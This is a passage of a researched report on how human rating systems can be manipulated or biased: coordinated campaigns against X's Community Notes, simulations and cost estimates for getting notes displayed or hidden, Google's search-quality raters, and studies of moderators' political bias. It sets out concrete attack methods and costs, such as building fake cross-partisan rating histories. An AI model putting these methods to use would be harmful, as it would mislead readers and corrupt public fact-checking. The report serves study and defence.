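The clearest case is the group of five pro-Conservative accounts that Indicator investigated. During the 2024 British general election, they tried to protect 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister, and by other accounts tied to the Conservative Party and its candidates. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts and wrote their own notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election.

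The identical wording is good evidence that the accounts worked together, or that one person ran several of them. Their effect is less clear. Notes on the 84 posts lost their helpful rating more often than usual, but about 30% of all displayed notes disappeared in the period that Chuai and colleagues studied, and ordinary Conservative supporters could rate these notes too. Indicator reports that some of the group's attempts failed and some of its objections were correct. Nobody has established who ran the accounts. A few weeks of activity on 84 posts was far too brief to count as capture.

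Other organisers have recruited raters publicly. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by Columbia University's Tow Center, describes a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra with more than 160,000 subscribers. In March 2025 its owner claimed on X that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. Volunteers wrote a note refuting this, and it earned a helpful rating in about three hours. The owner then asked the channel's subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day it lost its helpful status. The Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another called The General.

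The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it. Only subscribers who had enrolled in Community Notes could vote, and newly displayed notes attract hostile raters even without an appeal.

Democrats faced a similar accusation a week before the 2024 presidential election. *‘Block Community Notes We Don’t Like’* (2024), an article in the conservative outlet The Federalist, drew on messages from a Discord server for Kamala Harris campaign volunteers. It said that a Democratic National Committee employee had urged volunteers to vote down a note on one of the campaign's posts. It also described a training module on how to qualify to write notes. Staff allegedly wrote notes on Republican posts too, then asked volunteers to rate them helpful, so the server may have been used to get notes displayed as well as hidden.

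The Daily Dot's *Harris-Walz Discord locked down after user leaks chats* described the request to vote down the note and reported that the server had stopped accepting new members. The campaign had not commented publicly.

The leaked messages are better evidence of coordination than ratings alone, but they reveal little about whether the coordination worked. The Daily Dot inferred from the missing note that raters had voted it down. The Federalist likewise thought organised voting was a likely reason so few of the campaign's posts carried notes. But X never displays most notes, and the accurate notes DiResta found in the Los Angeles mayoral race failed with no sign of an organised campaign. The Federalist itself called the attempts to manipulate Community Notes "largely ineffective" and described a volunteer's long complaint about the bridging system.

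The two outlets also disagreed about the accuracy of the disputed note, which accused the campaign of taking Donald Trump's words out of context. The Federalist agreed with the note, while The Daily Dot said that its defenders were relying on a remark from a different event. Some of the volunteers may therefore have sincerely thought the note was wrong, but X's rules forbid coordinated manipulation regardless.

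### How many bad raters the formula can withstand

Researchers cannot tell from real ratings which raters are honest, so Truong and colleagues simulated a population in which they knew. They created 20,000 notes, each with a true level of helpfulness and a political slant, and 10,750 raters, each with a viewpoint and a degree of leniency. These raters cast about 1.84 million ratings. The team matched the mix of verdicts, and the number of ratings per note and per rater, to X's real data. They then ran X's scoring program and checked whether it displayed the notes that were actually helpful.

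In a small trial where 2,000 raters each judged all of 2,000 notes, the program made few mistakes and hid only 1.3% of the helpful notes. Real raters judge only a tiny fraction of notes. When ratings were that sparse, the program hid 30–40% of helpful notes, even when every rater was honest and nobody was polarised. It hid more than 80% when raters differed widely in how lenient they were.

The team then added dishonest raters, who marked down any note that seemed good enough to display. These raters did not coordinate, but once they made up about 12% of the population, X's program displayed only unhelpful notes.

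In another set of simulations, the dishonest raters marked down helpful notes only if they leaned one way. The program began hiding more of these notes when dishonest raters reached about 5% of all raters, and hid all of them at about 20%. Notes that leaned the other way were unaffected. This attack took more people than the indiscriminate kind, presumably because the dishonest raters still rated half of the notes honestly.

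The 20% figure assumes that honest raters are not polarised. If they are polarised and mostly rate notes from one side, the group could be much smaller. In the worst case, about 5% of raters could hide 90% of the notes they targeted.

The partisan raters that Truong and colleagues call "coordinated" share a target in the simulation but exchange no messages. Strangers who each decided to mark down the other party's best notes would have the same effect. The result therefore applies as much to partisan misreporting in general as to secret campaigns.

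X's filter for unreliable raters removes people whose ratings too often contradict the program's verdicts on notes. It works while dishonest raters are rare, because most good notes still pass and anyone who marks them all down builds up a poor record. Once dishonest raters exceed 12%, they block so many good notes that their ratings start to match the verdicts. In the partisan simulations, most of the raters the filter removed were honest, even while it still caught a good share of the dishonest ones.

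The filter's failure probably isn't the main cause of the collapse, because the results barely changed when the team switched it off. A better filter might still help, and Truong and colleagues suggest looking for raters who consistently undervalue displayed notes. They also suggest watching for a sudden drop in the share of one side's notes that get displayed, which fell from around 20% to around 1% in their simulations of the partisan attack. To use this sign, X would need an independent way to tell which side a note is on, because the program's own estimates can be inaccurate.

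These percentages do not translate directly to X. The simulation assigned notes at random, but a real group can concentrate on a few notes and make up a much larger share of their raters. On the other hand, the simulated attackers faced only the core formula and the filter, not X's newer safeguards, and no new volunteers joined to outvote them.

Real ratings also suggest that which notes appear can depend on very few people. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, reran X's scoring on about 184 million ratings, leaving out those from the busiest raters. Without the ten busiest, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes, or 3%, would not have appeared. Without the busiest 10,000, who are less than 1% of all raters, about 15,000 notes would have disappeared.

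The most active raters were also the most polarised. On notes about politicians and other partisan accounts, the most active tenth tended to favour Republicans. They may still be the system's most diligent volunteers, and nothing in the study suggests that the ten most active were cheating. Removing any large batch of ratings would change the status of some notes close to the threshold, and the team also had to unlock notes more than two weeks old, which X would not normally rescore. Still, the study gives a sense of how much damage a few very active accounts could do if somebody bought or stole them.

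### Faking agreement to display a note

Jay Baxter told TED that the formula makes it very difficult for a crowd with one viewpoint to get a bad note displayed. But the formula estimates raters' viewpoints only from their past ratings. Selvam and colleagues, who include Baxter, showed that a group could build rating histories that made its accounts look politically diverse. When those accounts all supported the same note, the formula would count their votes as agreement between opponents.

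The team tested the idea offline on a copy of X's data from January 2025. It created 100 simulated accounts and spread them across most of the range of viewpoints. It then calculated how many extra ratings real notes less than two weeks old would each need to reach 0.40.

| Note's starting score | Share that fewer than ten ratings could lift to 0.40 |
|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (the threshold for "not helpful") | 0% |
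| Below 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5–1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (the lowest half) | 7.0–10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (the threshold for display) | 27.2–31.6% |

*Each row includes the notes in the rows above it. Figures from Selvam and colleagues.*

The lower figure in each range assumes that the accounts' viewpoints are no more extreme than those the simulated accounts reached. The higher figure allows more extreme viewpoints, which some real raters have. The 10.7% in Selvam and colleagues' summary is therefore the less cautious estimate. Fewer than ten ratings were not enough to rescue any note that raters had firmly rejected.

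Accurate notes can score poorly too, so the same method could be used to show readers a true correction that honest raters had failed to agree on. Using it this way would still break X's rules, and readers would wrongly think that people on both sides had endorsed the note.

Selvam and colleagues also estimated what an attack would cost. Leaving out the cost of analysing X's data, which is close to zero, their model comes to:

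$$\text{cost} = \text{ratings needed} \times (\text{accounts per rating} \times \$3 + \$0.05)$$

Contributors must verify a phone number, and a month of cheap prepaid service costs $3. Each rating adds five cents for ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. If a note needs ten ratings and each account can cast one, the ratings cost $30.50 in total.

This rough figure leaves out the work of building a rating history for each account. The simulated accounts cast 100 ratings each, so at five cents a rating, ten accounts would add $50. Accounts must also be at least six months old. But a political campaign could easily afford this, and a group could reuse the same accounts on many notes to lower the cost per note.

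The team also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. The program in effect draws a straight line through a note's ratings, arranged by the raters' viewpoints, and takes the line's height at the centre as the score. If nearly everyone who likes the note has a similar viewpoint, a harsh rating from someone further out on the same side can tilt the line and raise its height at the centre. Selvam and colleagues regard this as a flaw. It also means investigators can't assume that everyone who rated a note "not helpful" was trying to hide it.

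### The safeguards X has added

X supplements the formula with other safeguards, including a check for accounts that rate the same notes together unusually often. X can discard their ratings or rescore a note without them to see how much the result changes. A group that attacks many notes is easier to detect than one that acts once and disappears, because repeated joint ratings leave a clearer pattern.

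X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that scores poorly without them needs more ratings. The excluded group is about 1,300 people if X counts everyone who has ever rated a note. This partly addresses the problem Nudo and colleagues found, because a small number of very active raters can no longer push a note over the threshold as easily.

Another rule requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. It stops a one-sided crowd but does little against accounts that pose as members of both sides. X's *コミュニティノートのアップデート*, a Japanese-language presentation on the website of Japan's communications ministry, lists new features to counter coordination between note writers and raters. These would be relevant to a group like the five British accounts, which both wrote and rated notes.

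All these measures leave attackers free to choose which notes they rate. Random assignment would prevent this, but X wants to keep the many ratings that people give while browsing. X already asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed of notes that need help, and the program now calculates a second score from these requested ratings alone. If the two scores differ by too much, X does not display the note. Selvam and colleagues developed this check in their study, and X adopted it before they published.

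If X asked a random 1% of raters about a given note, a group with ten accounts would usually not be asked at all. To have ten accounts asked, and so ten ratings counted, the group would need about 1,000 accounts, which would raise its phone service cost from $30 to $3,000. The 1% rate is only an illustration, so the hundredfold increase doesn't measure how well X's check works.

The check also protects less when fewer honest people respond. The 5,000 AI agents that Audrey Tang imagined would make up about 0.35% of the 1.41 million enrolled accounts, and so about the same share of a random sample. But if every sampled agent answered and only one person in 20 did, the agents would supply almost 7% of the answers.

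Small samples are also noisy. If 80% of all raters like a note, approval in a sample of 20 raters will often be as low as 70% or as high as 90% by chance. X therefore has to tolerate some difference between the two scores, which leaves attackers some room to inflate a note's score.

Most of these safeguards help keep bad notes from being displayed but do little to protect a good note that somebody wants to hide. The sampling check can stop X from displaying a note but, as Selvam and colleagues describe it, cannot restore one that a hostile group has voted down. The same is true of the activity check and the minimum-support rule. The exception is discarding the ratings of accounts that act together, which could help with both problems.

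One of X's quality rules may make it easier to hide notes. Raters can give reasons for their verdicts, and if enough of them make certain complaints, such as that a note's sources are unreliable, the score the note needs to be displayed rises from 0.40 to 0.50. When Selvam and colleagues tested the core formula alone, they found that a handful of hostile ratings could push many displayed notes below the threshold.

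X could use requested ratings to protect good notes as well. If a random sample of raters liked a note much more than the people who had chosen to rate it, X could keep the note up while it investigated. This would sometimes be a mistake too, and X would give up some of the caution that Twitter built into the system.

### Who can check the repairs

Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, the company that now runs X's programme, and the lead author had been an intern there. They deserve credit for publishing a weakness in their own product, but they report no test of how often the new check stops the attack or wrongly holds back a good note. They also had an incentive to describe the weakness as already dealt with.

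X's openness helps both attackers and investigators. Anyone can use the public code and the ratings that X releases after 48 hours to work out roughly where an account falls on the political spectrum. Selvam and colleagues saw no way to make this harder without giving up some transparency, but their study and the work of Nudo and colleagues depended on the same data. An attacker would know less about Meta's and TikTok's systems, but outsiders would also find it much harder to notice if five accounts tried to protect a politician there.

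The data behind these experiments are also getting old. Selvam and colleagues used ratings up to January 2025, and Truong and colleagues modelled their raters on data from June 2025, before X began letting people use AI to write notes in bulk that July. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) reports that X itself was running the six dominant AI writers by October.

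People still rate AI-written notes, so a hostile group can use the same methods as before. The need for support from both sides also limits how far X could slant the notes its AI accounts write. But a company that runs the main writers can choose which posts they examine, which gives it more influence over what gets corrected than any group of volunteers has had.

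## Search-quality raters and the protection of limited influence

Google's search raters have much less freedom than Community Notes volunteers. They judge the searches Google gives them and do not find out what happens to their ratings. Google says the ratings never directly change where a page appears. A political group would therefore seem to gain little by joining, although raters have more influence than Google's usual description suggests. Evidence from an American antitrust case shows that Google also used their scores to train the models that rank pages.

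### How raters judge search results

In November 2023, Google had about 16,000 raters working in more than 80 languages, with around 7,000 in North America. Each side-by-side test, in which raters compare current results with those from a proposed change, samples perhaps a few hundred searches.

Raters also score individual results on two measures. *Page quality* is how well a page achieves its purpose, and it depends partly on the reputation of the site and its author. *Needs met* is how useful the result is for that search. An excellent page about the Turkish city of Batman would score badly on needs met if someone in California searched for "batman", because that person almost certainly wants the superhero.

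Google turns these judgments into an overall measure called IS. One version covers the first five results and gives the top one twice the weight of the second and five times the weight of the fifth, according to *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023). Oard was an expert witness for the US government in the antitrust case.

In 2019, Google ran 383,605 search quality tests and 62,937 side-by-side experiments, and made more than 3,600 changes to its search engine. It also tests changes on a small share of real users, and its staff make the final decision. But raters can influence what the staff work on. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president for search, testified that staff often look at searches with low IS scores to find out what is going wrong.

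### Keeping politics out of the ratings

In May 2019, Google's manual told raters to represent the users in their area, but that instruction did not mention the raters' own politics. Political groups had been accusing Google of bias, and that December it added a line telling raters not to base ratings on their personal opinions, religious beliefs or political views. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality guidelines update emphasizes users of diverse backgrounds* reports that Google also added political affiliation to the manual's list of ways in which users differ. The line about personal views is still in Google's *General Guidelines* (2025).

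Raters may find this instruction hard to follow. They must also represent "the cultural standards of your rating locale", which may be political on a subject such as abortion. They must research each site's reputation too, but people on the left and right often disagree about which newspapers deserve a good one. The 2019 manual set especially high standards for pages about government, policy and law, so a rater's view of a site's reputation could matter most on political subjects.

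A conscientious rater could therefore try to be neutral and still mark down sites on the other political side. The instruction doesn't help Google detect this honest bias. Experiments on labellers' politics give better evidence of how common it is.

### What the antitrust case revealed

Google has said for years that it does not use ratings directly to rank pages, and it rightly points out that people could never rate every page on the web. But Google can use ratings to train a ranking system as well as to test one. Staff test a system by comparing scores for two versions and choosing between them. When ratings are used for training, software adjusts the system until its results fit the scores better, and the system then ranks billions of pages that no rater has seen.

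Google has done both. In its opinion on how to remedy Google's illegal monopoly in search, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that a ranking model called RankEmbed and its successor, RankEmbedBERT, were trained mainly on records of users' searches and scores from human raters. The court cited testimony by Nayak and by Google's own expert witness, so the finding does not rest on the word of Google's opponents.

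Oard's slides give a longer list, adapted from an exhibit by Google's expert. Google fine-tuned two other models, RankBrain and DeepRank, on rater scores. It also adjusted Navboost, a system built on users' clicks, to get the highest possible scores from raters. For two more components, Google used rater scores to learn how much weight their findings should get in the ranking. Oard called this "teaching to the test", because Google was training its search engine on the same kind of scores it used to compare itself with Bing.

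Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim suggested that the practice went further in a call whose notes became a trial exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). According to the notes, Google produces most of its ranking signals, the clues it uses to order pages, by fitting a formula to data such as page content, clicks and raters' labels. The notes give no breakdown of how much each kind of data contributes.

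Google had disclosed some of this itself. Its 2023 overview says that ratings help improve its systems by giving them "positive and negative examples", and the current manual says something similar. The May 2019 manual's explanation of the purpose of rating mentioned only evaluation. Google accurately states that no single rating directly moves a page, but that tells readers little about the combined effect of thousands of ratings.

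Raters can also affect an AI chatbot's answers. Google's Gemini models find web pages with a tool called FastSearch, which ranks them using signals from RankEmbed. A rater who has never seen a chatbot's answer may therefore have helped determine which pages the chatbot retrieves before answering.

### How far limited influence protects the results

A side-by-side judgment is very similar to a preference label, since both record which of two outputs a rater thinks is better. A system trained on either can apply a limited number of human opinions to cases that nobody rated. Raters who marked down one website they disliked would probably achieve nothing, but if they consistently marked down a class of similar sites, a model might learn to rank other sites of that kind lower.

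Search has some protections that an AI feedback pipeline may lack. Links, clicks and the text of a page also affect its rank, so raters are only one influence. Kim said that engineers build almost all of Google's signals by hand so they can see what has gone wrong and fix it. A reward model is usually a large neural network, which is much harder to inspect.

Assigning raters their tasks also protects against collusion by small groups. Suppose five randomly chosen raters judge each search and the majority decides, which is simpler than Google's actual method. If 160 of the 16,000 raters secretly work together, they will have a majority on only about one search in 100,000.

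Random assignment protects much less against a political leaning that many raters share. If 60% of raters lean the same way, they will hold a majority on about 68% of five-person panels, even if they never communicate. Larger panels would make this worse, because the majority side would win even more often.

Google already knows that raters tend to share certain errors. Internal documents quoted by Oard say that raters may not understand technical searches and sometimes undervalue recent pages. A slight shared political slant could also matter, because the differences Google measures can be small. Nayak testified that removing Wikipedia from the search index would lower the IS score by only about half a point.

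The protection is also weaker in small languages. An even split would give each language at most 200 raters, and many must have far fewer because so many raters work in North America. In a pool of 50, five friends would have a majority on about one panel in 200, which is 500 times as often as the 160 conspirators in the larger pool.

Raters have some control over which tasks they complete. They click a button to receive the next task, and they can return it if they lack the expertise to judge it. A partisan rater could keep returning nonpolitical tasks while waiting for political ones. Google warns raters that it may ask them to explain why they returned some tasks, depending on the number and type they return.

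### Why no campaign has come to light

Nobody has publicly documented an organised ideological campaign among Google's search raters. This is probably not mainly because Google keeps out people with a stake in the results, because Cyrus Shepard, who helps businesses rank higher on Google and has sometimes criticised the company, got a job as a rater that paid around $15 an hour. In *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, he describes failing the entry test at first, then passing after about two weeks of study.

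Shepard doubts that anyone realised what he did for a living. He joined out of curiosity and for the training, and he reports no attempt to slant his ratings. But his clients stood to gain from better rankings, and a political activist willing to study for two weeks could presumably have got in the same way. Rating is also paid work, unlike editing Wikipedia from a new account, so an infiltrator could earn money while waiting for a chance to do damage.

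The low reward is a more convincing explanation. Raters would have to slant many judgments over a long period and would probably never learn whether it had worked. People who want to change search results have quicker methods. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) records that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, partly because clicks are easy to manipulate. Content farms filled the web with cheap articles written to attract searches, and Kim recalled that some paid students 50 cents an article.

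Extreme political material has also reached the top of search results without any known help from raters. Nayak described reports that a Holocaust denier's page ranked first for the search "did the Holocaust occur". In response, Google changed its ranking to put reliable pages first. Activists who can publish pages that rank well have little reason to spend months as raters.

Checks on raters may also discourage a campaign. Google gives the same searches to a group of raters, so it or the outside firms could look for people who repeatedly disagree with the rest. This would work best against a few careless or dishonest raters, but badly against a political leaning shared by most of the group, because the check would then flag those who did not share it. Truong and colleagues found a similar weakness in Community Notes' filter.

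A campaign could also have happened without the public learning of it. Google does not publish raters' individual scores, so outsiders cannot check them. Raters sign confidentiality agreements, so one who noticed something odd might be afraid to speak publicly.

Google's rater manual used to be confidential, but it leaked so often that the company published it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). A campaign involving hundreds of raters would probably have leaked too. Five friends working in a language with few speakers could have kept quiet much more easily, so the lack of known cases is better evidence against a large campaign than a small one.

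Shepard later added that Google had ended its contract with Appen, the firm that employed him, and that he knew of no raters still working in North America. If he is right, the figure of 7,000 is badly out of date. He also mentioned speculation that Google acted because raters had unionised and wanted higher wages. Organising over pay is very different from conspiring to slant results, but it suggests that contractors who work separately can still find one another and organise.

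### What audits of search results can show

Conservatives and liberals have both complained about Google's rankings. Google's *Search ranking is based on many things, British politics isn’t one* says that studies by Stanford and *The Economist* found no political bias in its search and news results. It quotes *The Economist*'s conclusion that "Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics".

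Google has an interest in presenting these studies favourably. The quoted conclusion is also narrower than a finding that left- and right-leaning outlets do equally well. It would still hold if left-leaning outlets appeared more often, as long as their reporting was more reputable. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether people accept the measure of reputation.

An audit that finds balanced results reveals little about the raters, whose judgments could lean to the left while other signals push the results back towards the centre. Unbalanced results would not prove that raters were biased either, because more outlets on one side might publish the kind of page that people were searching for. If an audit adjusts for reputation, and the auditors judge reputation with the same slant as the raters, the adjustment will hide that slant.

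A direct test would give the same political pages to raters whose views the researchers knew, then compare their scores. Researchers could hide or swap the outlet's name to see whether raters respond to the reporting or to its source. Google could run such a test, but outsiders cannot do it with the company's existing scores. The court ordered Google to share some of its search and click data with qualified competitors, but the government conceded that Google did not have to share the raters' scores.

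## Content moderators, their politics and their employers' rules

Unlike Google's search raters, who never remove pages, a content moderator at a social network can delete a post with one click, often without anyone else having to agree. Moderators who favoured their own political side could therefore immediately harm the other. But paid moderators work under detailed rules and regular checks, so their employers' rules may influence their decisions more than their politics do.

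### How moderators decide

Paid moderators compare each post with a long list of definitions, exceptions and examples. To apply a rule on hate speech, for instance, a moderator may have to work out who the target is and whether the rules protect that group and forbid that kind of insult.

An auditor rechecks a sample of a moderator's decisions, and the moderator's accuracy score is the percentage the auditor agrees with. A moderator with a low score can lose their job. Some posts also get a second review before the company removes them.

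Second review is a strong defence against a small group of conspirators. Suppose 1% of moderators work together. If one randomly chosen moderator judges each post, the group decides one post in 100. If two must agree before a post comes down, both will belong to the group in about one case in 10,000. As with panels of search raters, the defence is much weaker against a shared leaning. If 60% of moderators lean the same way, both reviewers will lean that way 36% of the time.

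Studies of moderators' politics record how people judge posts on their own, so they measure honest bias, perhaps mixed with some individual misreporting. They do not test for organised misreporting.

### Volunteers with few rules

The clearest political bias appears among unsupervised moderators. Reddit leaves many removals to the volunteers who run its forums. Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, estimated the politics of moderators and of 1.2 million users, and found that moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that opposed their views. On a scale from 0 for a staunch Republican to 100 for a staunch Democrat, the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62, according to Dataconomy (2024).

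The pattern of removals matters more than that four-point difference, which would not matter if moderators treated both sides alike. In an interview for Godfrey's *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (2024), Huang said that the bias was not limited to one side and that platforms give volunteers like these practically no guidelines or oversight. Users who lost comments later wrote less about politics in the same forum than similar users did, so each removal probably prevented other comments too.

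People who argue with a forum's majority may also be ruder than its regulars, which would give even a fair moderator more reason to delete their comments. Experiments can control for this by showing the same comments to both sides. In *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues asked 223 Americans with a position on abortion to help a blog delete inappropriate comments. The participants, who had no detailed rulebook, removed 25.6% of the comments that opposed their position and 20.4% of those that supported it.

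One side's comments in that experiment were more offensive than the other's. But the bias appeared in two more studies, one on abortion and one on gun rights, and it affected polite comments too.

Nearly all of the gap in the first experiment came from people who saw the cause as part of who they were. The researchers had measured this two weeks earlier. These participants removed about 30% of opposing comments and 16% of supportive ones, while people who felt less attached to the cause removed about 21% and 20%. This is a particular problem for volunteer systems, because people who care intensely about a subject are probably the most eager to moderate discussions of it.

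### Paid workers with instructions

Politics still influences people's judgments when they are paid and given definitions. For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues recruited 109 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks, to judge 30 tweets each, all aimed at public figures. Workers said whether each of the first 15 was sexist hate speech, then labelled each of the other 15 as one of five kinds of hate speech or as "not hate speech". The researchers compared these answers with labels that three of them, including a specialist in anti-discrimination law, had agreed on.

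| | Left-leaning workers | Right-leaning workers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts, yes-or-no task | 70.3% | 62.6% |
| Agreement with the experts, detailed task | 68.7% | 53.6% |
| Tweets marked as hate speech, yes-or-no task | 28.9% | 41.5% |
| Tweets marked as hate speech, detailed task | 45.4% | 68.1% |

*Averages from Hettiachchi and colleagues.*

In this study, right-leaning workers marked many more tweets as hate speech than left-leaning workers did. Experts had marked 36% of the whole set. The political gap in agreement with the experts roughly doubled when workers had more categories to choose from, so more detailed rules do not necessarily make people more consistent.

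Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of accuracy. If the experts' idea of hate speech was closer to that of left-leaning workers, those workers would score better without being more careful. The workers also agreed very little with one another. Their agreement on the yes-or-no task was 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The team interviewed nine other workers while they labelled tweets. Most said they followed the instructions over their own opinions, largely because they might not get paid otherwise. "Do I think it's always hate speech? No, but uh, you follow the rules," one said. Another said that if the instructions asked them to label hate speech without defining it, they would have to rely on their own idea of it. A third, who had years of experience and a good standing on the site, felt free to take a more personal view. Workers may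 exaggerate their obedience when they talk to a researcher who is paying them, but their explanation makes sense, and it wouldn't apply to volunteers on Reddit, who have no wage to lose.

Politics had much less effect on a simpler task. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) showed sentences about political parties to 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States, and asked what position each party was taking. Some sentences were clear, such as one saying that Republicans want to make immigration more difficult. Others were vague, such as one saying that Republicans say many immigrants are crossing the border, which strictly speaking takes no position.

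People who were politically far from a party read its position about as accurately as people close to it. Nearly everyone understood the clear sentences, but many people read a position into the vague ones. Their own politics made a small difference to how they read the vague sentences, and the direction of that difference depended on the country and on how strictly the researchers defined a position. The researchers preregistered their plan for the Dutch experiment. They repeated the design in the United States without preregistering it, and added the looser definition later.

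The researchers also replaced the party's name with an "X" for some participants. This did not reduce the differences between people with different politics, but it lowered the overall share who saw a position in a vague sentence from 85% to 80%.

The two studies probably differ in large part because saying what a party wants is easier than deciding whether an insult is hateful enough to remove. A moderator's politics matter little when a rule settles the case, but can matter a lot when the rule depends on a word like "contemptuous" or "inappropriate".

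### Mixed panels

Companies could accept that individuals are biased and combine people whose biases differ. *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) tested this with tweets that Russian operatives had posted before and after the 2016 American election. Some of the accounts targeted liberals, some targeted conservatives, and others shared news. The researchers told Mechanical Turk workers that a real website was banning political content and needed their help to find it. In half of the conditions they asked simply, "Is this political?", and in the other half they used Twitter's own policy.

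A worker's party made no significant difference to accuracy, but workers made more mistakes on tweets from accounts that targeted liberals. With the bare question, they were right about 69% of those tweets, compared with about 83% of tweets from accounts that targeted conservatives. Only about one in eight of the tweets aimed at liberals was political, by the researchers' count, so most of the mistakes must have been non-political tweets that workers labeled political. A website that relied on these workers would have removed too many posts written for liberals.

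The researchers then pooled the answers of two or three workers per tweet. Taking the majority's answer did not help. They got better results by treating a tweet as political if even one worker said so, and under that rule a politically mixed team had more than twice the odds of being right. For a news tweet judged with the bare question, their model implies that the chance of being right rises from about 83% to 92%.

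This is the best direct evidence for mixed panels, but it has some problems. Three-person teams are more likely to be mixed than pairs are, and the model did not adjust for team size. It is also hard to explain why the reported share of political tweets caught fell from around 70% for individuals to around 40% for teams. If one vote is enough for a team to catch a tweet, the team should catch at least as many as its average member. The paper also reports 468 workers, but the exclusions it lists would leave 281. Mixed panels should be tested in a larger study before a company relies on them.

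Some of the same researchers had already tried to make individual workers more careful. *PairWise* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that puts two workers on the same post at the same time. Each can see the other's answers, mouse movements and political affiliation. Psychological research suggests that people control their biases better when they must answer to someone they consider legitimate. The paper reports no results because the experiment was still running.

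PairWise could also make the second opinion less useful. A mixed panel helps because people notice different things, and a worker who can see a partner's answer may copy it. Raters on Community Notes seem to have started conforming when X began scoring them on whether their ratings matched the outcome.

### Facebook's Trending Topics

Trending Topics was Facebook's list of popular news subjects. Software proposed subjects, and a small team of contractors decided which to accept and wrote short descriptions. In May 2016, Gizmodo reported that a conservative former member of the team had accused colleagues of keeping out popular stories about conservative politicians and stories from conservative websites. Other former members denied deliberately suppressing such stories.

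Facebook investigated and sent its findings to John Thune, the Republican senator who had asked for an explanation. The company said the team had approved liberal and conservative subjects at virtually identical rates. It found no evidence of systematic bias and could not confirm the specific accusations, but could not rule out isolated misconduct or unintentional bias.

The equal approval rates are evidence against a large, crude bias, but the team could still have been unfair if one side's proposed stories were stronger. Facebook was also investigating itself with data that outsiders could not see.

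One of Facebook's rules could have produced much of what the conservative contractor noticed. The team used a list of ten major news outlets, including Fox News, to help judge how important a story was. A subject covered mainly by smaller conservative websites would have been less likely to be judged important, no matter who applied the rule. Facebook dropped the list after its investigation.

That August, Facebook dismissed the contractors and gave software a larger role. Within days, the list was promoting a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. In removing the people accused of bias, Facebook had also removed a check on whether stories were true. Facebook closed Trending Topics in 2018. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues attribute the closure to complaints of political bias, while Facebook said people were finding it less useful.

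### Meta's move to Texas

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would move its moderation teams out of California and base its American content review in Texas. He wanted the work done "in places where there is less concern about the bias of our teams", according to the transcript in Hendrix's *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (2025). He offered no figures to show that the California teams had been biased or that teams in Texas would be less so.

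The Texas Tribune's *Meta to move content moderators to Texas* (2025) reports that Meta did not immediately say how many employees would move or how relocating would improve their work. Samuel Woolley, a propaganda researcher, told the newspaper that the decision was partly practical and partly political, because the incoming Trump administration saw Texas very differently from California.

Zuckerberg was talking about trust, and some people do distrust how companies choose moderators. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), several participants complained that companies would choose them to reflect a political viewpoint. A move to Texas might reassure some conservatives, but it might equally worry liberals. A survey before and after the move would have been a simple way to find out.

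The effect on decisions is likely to be small even if the move changes the teams' politics. If a team were 70% liberal and 30% conservative, and its members were as biased as the people in the abortion experiment, it would remove about 24% of conservative comments and 22% of comparable liberal ones. Replacing it with an evenly split team would bring both figures to 23%. The experiment's participants had no detailed rules or audits, so the change among professional moderators could be smaller still. A state's election results are also a poor guide to the politics of the people who apply for moderation jobs there.

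Meta changed its rules on the same day, and this probably mattered far more. It lifted restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender, so moderators in any state would have to leave up posts they would previously have removed. It also limited its automatic filters to illegal and severe violations, and required more certainty before removing a post.

These simultaneous changes make it almost impossible to measure the relocation's effect. Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between late 2024 and early 2025. Cutting back the filters could explain that drop even if the move to Texas had no effect. Meta also defines mistakes by its own rules, which had just become more permissive.

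### What an audit cannot find

Mixed panels have some experimental support, though the main study has problems. The evidence for audits is less direct. Workers say they follow instructions when their pay depends on it, and the unsupervised volunteers on Reddit show what can happen without such checks, but none of these studies compared audited moderators with unaudited ones. Second review should stop small groups, for the reasons of probability given earlier. To counter honest bias, it probably needs a second reviewer who sees things differently, since majority voting did not improve accuracy in the panel experiment. Meta has begun using AI models for second opinions before some removals, but these models could repeat the first reviewer's mistakes if they were trained on similar decisions.

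No comparable evidence supports relocating or replacing a team. Such moves are quick to announce and visible to the public, which may be why they appeal to companies under political pressure.

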